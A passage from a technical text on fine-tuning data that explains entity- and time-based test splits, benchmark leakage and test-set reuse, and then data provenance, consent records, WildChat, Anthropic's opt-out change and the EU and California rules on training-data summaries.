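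Questions that a language model writes from news reports have a different bias, because news is mostly about things that happened. One such question is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same dataset, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their result shows that such shortcuts could have raised published scores, but not that they did.

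### A split for the shop's conversations

The shop wants to know how well its model will handle new customers in the months after training. It can build the test set in seven steps:

1. Define the entity. Here it is the customer, because the live model will meet new ones. For model-written data, it may be the original question from which a model wrote a family of paraphrases.
2. Link all records that share an email address, phone number or order number. If record 1 shares an order with record 2, and record 2 shares a phone number with record 3, all three form one group.
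3. Assign whole groups to training or test at random.
4. Set a cutoff date, here 31 May. Training groups keep only records up to that date, and test groups only later ones.
5. Leave a gap for outcomes that arrive late. The shop drops all June records, and any training record it had not settled by 30 June. The test period is July and August.
6. Remove near-duplicates across the boundary, with the methods described earlier.
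7. Freeze the set. The shop stores the test records with their correct answers, and keeps those customers out of all later training data.

The table applies these steps to ten conversations.

| Record | Opened | Email | Phone | Order | Settled | Group and side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | ana | – | 101 | 10 March | A, training | Training |
| 2 | 18 April | – | 0101 | 101 | 25 April | A, training | Training |
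| 3 | 9 July | a.work | 0101 | 160 | 15 July | A, training | Dropped: after the cutoff |
| 4 | 12 April | ben | – | 112 | 20 April | B, test | Dropped: before the test period |
| 5 | 11 August | ben | – | 171 | 30 August | B, test | Test |
| 6 | 2 May | cleo | – | 120 | 5 May | C, training | Dropped: nearly identical to 9 |
| 7 | 28 May | dev | – | 131 | 9 July | D, training | Dropped: settled too late |
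| 8 | 14 June | eva | – | 140 | 20 June | E, training | Dropped: in the gap |
| 9 | 21 July | gita | – | 166 | 2 August | F, test | Test |
| 10 | 20 May | hal | – | 128 | 27 May | G, training | Training |

Ana uses two email addresses, so a split by email alone would have treated her as two people. Cleo and Gita sent almost the same long complaint and may be one person with two accounts. The shop removes the copy of the complaint in the training set, so the test set still reflects what customers send. Short questions such as "Where is my order?" can stay in both sets, because customers will keep asking them.

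Record 7 shows why the gap is needed. The conversation began in May, but the decision dates from July and may follow rules that the shop introduced after the cutoff. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in financial prediction, recommends similar gaps, called embargo windows. The shop should also freeze the set only after it has settled every case from July and August. If it left out the open cases, the test would contain too many quick and simple ones.

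Splitting by both entity and time discards data. If a fifth of the groups go to the test side and a quarter of all records date from after the cutoff, about 60% of the records remain for training and 5% for testing. The shop loses the other 35%, plus the records in the gap. It could lose less by testing only on customers who first wrote after the cutoff, but then the test would contain no long-standing customers like Ben.

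### Staff, templates and rare cases

Linking records by everything they share can leave no separate groups to divide between the training and test sets. Suppose ten clerks at a shop serve 1,000 customers, and most customers deal with more than one clerk. If the shop links records by clerk as well as by customer, nearly all the records will probably end up in one group. A standard email footer or a placeholder phone number can have the same effect.

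The right entity to separate by depends on what will be new when the model is in use. The shop does not need to separate clerks if it wants the model to write like its present staff. If it plans to sell the model to other shops, it needs to separate by shop and test on conversations from shops outside the training data. To measure how much the score depends on one clerk or template, the shop can retrain without the records from that clerk or template and see how far the score on those records falls. This only works for links between records that somebody has thought of. Kapoor and Narayanan call the general problem hard, because researchers may not know how their records depend on each other. For instance, two proteins from the same family can be too similar to put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

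Grouping also makes the test set more likely to miss a rare kind of case. Suppose the data contain 20 legal threats, all from four customers, and each customer's group of records has a 10% chance of going into the test set. The chance that the test set contains no legal threats is then 66% (0.9⁴), compared with 12% (0.9²⁰) if the shop assigned records individually. The shop can avoid this by assigning the groups with rare cases first, or by extending the test period.

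A score is also unreliable when the test set contains only a few rare cases. One of the civil-war papers, by Blair and Sambanis, reported a score of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score.

### What the base model already knows

A cutoff in the fine-tuning data does not limit what the base model learned in pre-training. The shop's private conversations were probably not in the pre-training text, but if that text runs to August, it may cover a July product recall that determined the outcome of several refund requests. The test period should therefore also begin after the base model's cutoff, with a buffer.

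Even partial knowledge of an outcome can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's omitted them. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A single document with the outcome lowered the average squared error by about 0.01, and 64 documents lowered it by 0.063.

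Because the error is squared, even a vague memory of the outcome helps a lot. If a forecaster with no memory of the outcome gives an event a probability of 0.4 and it happens, the squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that a drop in scores is weak evidence of leakage. They tested five leading models only on questions with outcomes at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. Scores can fall without leakage because a model's training data is more informative about the time around its cutoff and gradually goes out of date.

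Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with another that cannot have seen the answers. When they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes existed, GPT-5.5 had an unexplained advantage of 0.078 on questions from just before its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five other models whose scores had looked suspicious on the simpler check, though their tests could have missed small effects.

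### Real change over time

The shop can misread a drop in accuracy in the same way. Suppose its model decides correctly for 80% of held-out customers in the training months but for only 72% in July and August. The shop may have shortened its refund period in July, and no model could have learned the new rule from older conversations, so the shop could mistake the effect of the rule change for poor generalisation.

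To find out, the shop can train a second model with July and August conversations from other customers added to the data, and test it on the same set. If the second model scores 80%, the first one lacked current information, and newer data or the current policy in the prompt should help. If it also scores 72%, the later cases are probably harder. The second model is useful only for this diagnosis, because its score does not predict how the shop's next model will do in September.

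### Wear through repeated use

A test set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 versions of the shop's model are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and the shop tests each on 500 conversations. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the versions made independent errors, the best of the 20 would score about 83% on average. Versions of one model share many errors, so the best score would be inflated by less than this, but the inflation still grows with the number of versions. The test set loses reliability faster if staff read the failures and write training examples to match.

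The shop should use a separate development set for everyday choices, keep the frozen test set for final decisions, and log every use. A test set that has been used too often can still serve as a development set while the shop builds a new test set with data from later months and other customers.

A single test period can also reward luck. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who treats the result of a coming election as certain. If many questions depend on the election, this forecaster has an even chance of doing very well on all of them, and one who guesses correctly will almost always beat one who gives honest probabilities. Similarly, one large recall in July could decide which version of the shop's model looks best. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates.

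### Benchmarks with dated questions

Some public benchmarks date every question so that testers can choose ones newer than a model's training data. The best-known for programming is *LiveCodeBench* (2024), which collects problems from coding contests. Its leaderboard lets visitors choose a period and blurs the names of models that may have trained on problems from that period.

Comparing scores by date has revealed real problems. Zhang and Stadie compared older models' scores on LiveCodeBench with those of models that have 2025 cutoffs. GPT-4o's relative score fell by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at any other date tested.

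Splitting a test set by date only helps while new questions are being added. According to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench as of July 2026 had no problems from after April 2025. All 1,055 problems are therefore older than GPT-5.5's cutoff, so no date range gives a clean test of that model. Vals AI, a testing company, has archived the benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* page lists it as not saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are still far enough below the maximum to tell them apart.

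Researchers still use it for models with earlier cutoffs, but a recent period leaves few problems. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, had 58 left after removing 12 whose official solutions failed their own tests. At an accuracy near 50%, that gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The removal rule is a good way to repair a test set because it depended only on the official solutions and the researchers applied it before running any model.

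*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that keeps adding problems from Codeforces and two olympiad-level contests, the ICPC and the IOI. ForecastBench, the source of Zhang and Stadie's forecasting questions, goes further by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no model can have memorised them. However, Paleka and colleagues point out that a system with web access can copy the forecasts of human crowds.

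### When a random split is right

A random split is the right choice if the model will work on the same entities and the same period as its training data. Suppose the shop has an archive of 50,000 conversations, labels a random 5,000 by topic, and wants a model to label the other 45,000. The 45,000 involve the same customers and months as the 5,000, so a random part of the 5,000 is a fair test. An entity-safe split would underestimate the model's accuracy on this job. Kapoor and Narayanan count shared entities as an error only if the claim is about new entities. A random split also suits problems that a program generates independently, such as random sums, once the developer has removed duplicates.

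A live assistant will serve both new and returning customers, and all of their conversations will be later than its training data. The shop can score the two groups separately and weight the results by how often it expects each. To test returning customers, it can use records it dropped, such as Ana's July conversation, which is later than the cutoff and comes from a customer who appears in the training data.

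## Provenance and consent records for training examples

Provenance is the record of where an example came from and what people or programs did to it afterwards. A consent record shows who allowed its use, for what purpose and until when. The shop could separate its conversations by customer and date only because it had stored an email address, an order number and a settlement date with them. Public fine-tuning data often lack such details, and the page that hosts a dataset may omit the licence or list the wrong one.

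### Tracing 1,858 datasets

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, which together contain 1,858 datasets. Collections often repackage other collections, so the audit traced each dataset back to the websites, books or models that its text came from. It counts 450 datasets in FLAN v2, one of Tülu 3's sources. A row labelled only "FLAN v2" could have come from any of them.

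To find the licences, the auditors worked in four steps:

1. They gathered every licence listed for a dataset on three hosting and indexing sites, in its paper and in the collection.
2. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data, as opposed to the accompanying code.
3. They recorded the type of licence, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They noted whether it ruled out commercial use, required credit, or required adapted versions to carry the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they used the strictest terms.

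The table uses the paper's counts to compare the sites with the auditors' findings. The last column covers the 432 datasets that the auditors classed as non-commercial or academic-only.

| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Listed licences in the right category | Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 67% | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 46% | 122 |
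| Papers with Code | 70% | 86% | 7 |

The auditors' own search reduced the share of datasets without a licence to 31%. They suggest that many errors arose because contributors assumed the licence for a project's code also covered its data.

Mahari and colleagues also report that the three sites were too permissive in 29%, 27% and 16% of cases. These figures include restricted datasets for which a site listed no licence. The 122 mislabelled datasets on Hugging Face are the more serious problem, because a careful developer would investigate a missing licence but might trust a wrong one.

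The audit is limited by its date, 2023, and by its reliance on what creators said about their datasets. It also treats OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using outputs to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. The terms are a contract, and lawyers dispute whether they bind someone who downloads the outputs from a third party.

Choosing data by licence also changes what the model learns. The restricted datasets covered an average of 3.4 kinds of task, compared with 1.7 for the commercially usable ones, and included more creative writing, brainstorming and explanation. A company that drops the restricted datasets shifts its mixture towards translation, classification and short answers, and may have to commission replacements.

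### Four questions about one example

A licence usually covers only the rights that the licensor holds. Developers also need to know who wrote the text, whose personal data it contains and what the contributors agreed to. The answers can differ within a single dataset. SQuAD, the reading test mentioned earlier, pairs paragraphs from more than 500 Wikipedia articles with more than 100,000 questions that hired crowd workers wrote about them.

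| Question | A SQuAD item | A conversation at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | Wikipedia's editors and a crowd worker | A customer and a clerk, or a model |
| Who holds rights in it? | The editors in the paragraph, and probably SQuAD's creators in the question | Possibly the customer in the request and the shop in the reply |
| Whose personal data does it contain? | Anyone the paragraph describes | The customer and anyone the customer mentions |
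| What did the contributors agree to? | A free licence for the editors, a paid task for the worker | The shop's terms on that day |

Permission in one row of the table doesn't establish permission in the others. A customer may allow the shop to train on a complaint that names a neighbour who hasn't consented. A dataset's creators may license their questions freely without owning the paragraphs those questions are about. Mahari and colleagues observe that most developers nevertheless assume they alone own their datasets.

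Model-written text also comes with the terms of the company that provides the model. The audit gives the example of WizardCoder, a coding model whose licence allowed commercial use although its training data came from OpenAI's models.

### Permission that changes after collection

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, examined how permission changes over time. They sampled about 14,000 web domains whose text appears in three public pre-training collections. Using monthly archived copies from January 2016 to April 2024, they checked each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, in which the owner tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages) what they may visit.

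In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three collections came from sites that fully blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5–7% overall and 20–33% among the largest sites. A site counted if it blocked just one of these crawlers, so a single developer would lose less text than these figures suggest. The largest sites in C4, one of the collections, blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of their text and Meta's from 4.1%.

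Sites' terms of service often conflicted with their robots.txt files. About 45% of C4's text came from sites whose terms restricted crawling, far more than robots.txt blocked. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, which they can't easily interpret.

The study concerns pre-training data, but developers who build fine-tuning sets from forums or help pages face the same difficulty. C4's pages date from April 2019, so a record containing only "crawling allowed" could have been right then and wrong five years later. The record should also include the date of the check and a copy of the notice. Even these may not establish consent, and Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether a site that blocked no crawlers had consented.

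### WildChat and Anthropic's consumer chats

A developer gets clearer permission by asking the people who write the prompts. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected WildChat, one of the chat datasets in Tülu 3, by offering free access to OpenAI's chat models on a public page. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that their data could be published or shared. The agreement allowed research, service improvement and product development, and let the researchers keep the data for as long as necessary. The 2024 release has about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

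Users explicitly consented to publication in exchange for free access. But the term "product development" is broad, and the agreement set no end date. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the offer may also have attracted people on lower incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model's limits.

WildChat's users could not consent for other people. *WildVis* (2024) describes a user who seemed to work for an immigration service and had disclosed sensitive information about clients. WildChat's makers had used software to remove names, phone numbers and other identifying details, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found deeply personal disclosures and reported them to the makers. According to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), the makers have also redacted data when users asked.

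Redacting a conversation doesn't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reduces this problem for its own data by requiring users to fetch the text from the official WildChat release. If WildChat's makers have redacted a conversation by then, it will be missing from the derived dataset too.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let users of its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether new and resumed chats could be used for training. Existing users had until 8 October to decide and could not continue without choosing. The change did not apply to business, government or education services.

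Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes Claude.ai's change in data usage consent as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users enabled the setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* criticises the pop-up for its large "Accept" button and small training switch, which was on by default. A user who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch allowed training.

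| | WildChat | Anthropic's consumer chats |
|---|---|---|
| What the user got | Free access to a chatbot | Continued use of a service they already had |
| Default | No access without agreeing | Training allowed unless switched off |
| Who receives the text | Anyone who downloads the dataset | Anthropic, which says it doesn't sell users' data |
| Retention | As long as necessary | Five years with permission to train, otherwise 30 days |
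| Withdrawal | Redaction in later releases | Turning off the setting or deleting a chat |

WildChat's request for permission was clearer, and Anthropic's default made it easier to give permission by accident. But Anthropic's users can withdraw more easily because their chats are linked to an account, while WildChat's users can't recall the published copies if they change their minds.

A simple yes or no is a poor record of consent. For an opt-out system, the record should include the wording on the screen, the default setting, whether the user changed it, and any exceptions to the opt-out. For example, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks policy changes, Anthropic's July 2026 policy lets the company use a chat after an opt-out if a safety review flags the chat or the user reports it.

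### A record for one row

A datasheet is a standard document that describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing and maintenance. Datasheets help people decide whether to use a dataset, but hundreds of them are hard to combine. Mahari and colleagues propose Data Provenance Cards, which store sources, licences, creators and other details in a structured form. A program can search these cards and join them when developers merge datasets.

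Both describe whole datasets. To remove one customer's conversation, the shop needs a record for each row. Here is one for an invented refund conversation:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Row and parent | R-2041, a reworded copy of R-0877 |
| Source and date | Web support form, 12 February 2026 |
| Prompt written by | Customer C-310 |
| Response written by | Clerk 4, then model M2 with system prompt P3 |
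| Rights and terms | Shop's terms, version 5; M2 provider's terms of January 2026 |
| Consent | To train the shop's own assistant, until 12 February 2028 |
| Transformations | Name and address masked; response reworded on 20 February |
| Labeller and guideline | Annotator 7, guideline version 2 (refunds within 60 days) |
| Split | Training |
| Used in | Models 11 and 12 |

If the customer withdraws consent, the shop can't search for their name, because it has been masked. Instead, the shop can use the code C-310 to find the original conversation, then use the parent field to find every reworded copy, including any that lost the customer code. The last field shows which models have already been trained on the row. The shop has to keep the list that links codes to customers separately and restrict access to it, because the list makes masked conversations identifiable again.

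When the shop shortens its refund period to 30 days in March, it searches for refund conversations labelled under version 2, the old guideline, and checks how long after purchase each customer wrote. Examples that grant a refund on day 20 are still correct, but those that grant one on day 45 need relabelling or removal. If the shop deleted every conversation from before March instead, it would lose good examples about deliveries and repairs. It would also miss any April conversation that an annotator had labelled under the old guideline.

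Later, the live assistant starts promising that a courier will collect faulty kettles, a service the shop doesn't offer. The promise appears in 100 of the 10,000 training rows. Ninety of those are among the 1,000 rows whose responses model M2 reworded under system prompt P3, so the promise appears in 9% of those 1,000 rows and about 0.1% of the rest. The shop can compare the reworded responses with their parent responses to see whether M2 added the promise. It can then repair the affected rows and retrain to test whether they caused the fault. The same fields help with copied habits such as the goblin metaphors, and the shop needs the dates and customer codes for its splits.

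### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting R-2041 from the training file doesn't change models 11 and 12, which have already learned from it. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* describes the same limit for users who opt out. Anthropic stops using their stored chats in future training runs, but the data remain in runs that have already started and in finished models.

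A row's influence can also spread to other models. If model 12 wrote examples for model 13, those examples may pass on something model 12 learned from the deleted row, even though none of them repeats that row's text. Reward models, saved checkpoints and backups also need separate attention.

The surest remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the row. If the shop keeps private data out of pre-training, it can return to the original base model every three months and fine-tune it again on the rows it still has permission to use. A customer who withdraws would wait at most three months, plus the training time, for a replacement model. Methods called machine unlearning try to remove an example's influence without full retraining, but the developer must then test whether they have worked, and a model that no longer repeats a customer's words may still have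 learned something else from them.

Withdrawals can also change the behaviour that the remaining examples specify. Of the ten identical refund requests, seven ended in a refund. If one of the three disappointed customers withdraws, the share of requests granted rises from 70% to 78%. If all three withdraw, the model learns to grant every such request. The shop should honour the withdrawals, then check whether the remaining data still reflect its policy and write new examples if they do not.

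People may find it harder to have their data removed if a developer took it from the public web. Anthropic says it does not link personal data in such material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find a person's data when they ask to have it removed.

### Public summaries of training data

Laws on training data mostly require public summaries, which are much less detailed than a record for each row. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template for this summary a "common minimal baseline". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*, the template has applied since 2 August 2025, with a grace period. It covers post-training as well as pre-training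 data.

Most companies that fine-tune someone else's model don't take on this duty. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, making two passes over a million examples of 1,000 tokens each. It trains on 2 billion tokens, so it uses roughly 0.01% of the original computing power. A company that exceeds the threshold only has to document its own modification.

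Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. It can request information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013 can apply to much smaller training runs. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes a court's description of the law, which lists twelve topics. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), they include the sources of the data, when developers collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. The law's definition of a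 developer includes those who substantially modify a system, such as by fine-tuning that materially changes its performance.

xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's training data transparency law, AB 2013, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will. In March 2026 the court refused to suspend the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The court has not made a final decision on whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed, and *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by CAIDP, which supports the law, expected a ruling later in 2026.

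### Data-protection rules on consent

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to the shop's conversations with customers in the EU however little computing the training run uses. The shop needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box does not count. People can withdraw consent later, though this does not make earlier use unlawful.

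On these grounds, The Decoder concludes that Anthropic's pop-up clearly failed the GDPR's standard. That would follow if Anthropic relied on consent, but Wheeler notes that the revised terms refer to a "legitimate interest", a separate legal basis that doesn't require people to tick anything. People can still object, and Anthropic must show that it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and that their rights do not outweigh its interest. The switch's default position is relevant to that balance, but it doesn't settle the question as it would under consent.

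A consent record should therefore name the legal basis. If the shop enters "consent" for every customer who did not opt out, it will be recording a kind of permission it never obtained.

### Cost, trade secrets and coarse summaries

Detailed records cost money, but less when they are kept from the start. For the 2023 audit, volunteers read about 500 papers by hand to find the original sources of the text, and almost a third of the datasets still had no identifiable licence. Most of that work was needed because nobody had kept the information together. Software can record the date, the model, the system prompt and each transformation when it creates a row. At a kilobyte per record, a million rows need only a gigabyte of storage. Old public collections are harder to document, and a developer may have to accept a dataset-level record for them or leave them out.

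Secrecy is a more reasonable concern about public summaries than about internal records, which can stay private. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argues that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP objects that much of xAI's data came from other people. But a company's selection and proportions of data could be valuable even if every source is public. However, a summary can omit those proportions, and in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law's requirements modest on their face.

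A summary that leaves out enough to protect trade secrets may be too coarse to help the people whose data it describes. From an entry such as "Customer conversations, 2023 to 2026", a customer can't tell whether their complaint is in the set, and a developer can't tell why a model promises to send a courier. The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the California law, that transparency helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. A coarse summary can still help somewhat, for instance by revealing that a company trains on customer chats at all, and a regulator can use it to decide where to ask for more.

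Contributors who want to withdraw need a way to find their own examples, which could require the developer to store more about their identity. The developer could instead give each contributor a random code when they consent and store only that code with the conversation. The contributor could then use the code to withdraw without giving a name. This would have suited WildChat, whose users had no accounts, though anyone who lost the code would have to describe the conversation.

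### Whether records improve behaviour

Mahari and colleagues argue that poor understanding of training data can lead to leaked test questions, exposed personal information, unintended behaviour and worse models. They cite earlier work for these risks, but in their audit they did not train models to test whether better documentation prevents them.

Earlier cases give only indirect evidence that detailed records help. Because Ai2 published its training data, outsiders could trace Tülu 3's habits to particular collections and find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's data. But they benefited mainly from access to the data and might have found the same problems without detailed records. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims about inventors, even though its data were unusually well documented from the start.

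An experiment could separate the effect of having records from that of having access to the data. Two groups of engineers would receive the same training set, with planted faults such as outdated refund decisions and a false promise introduced by one rewording model. Only one group would have row-level records. The researchers would count the faults each group found, the hours it took and the good examples it deleted by mistake, then train a model on each repaired set and compare the models' behaviour.
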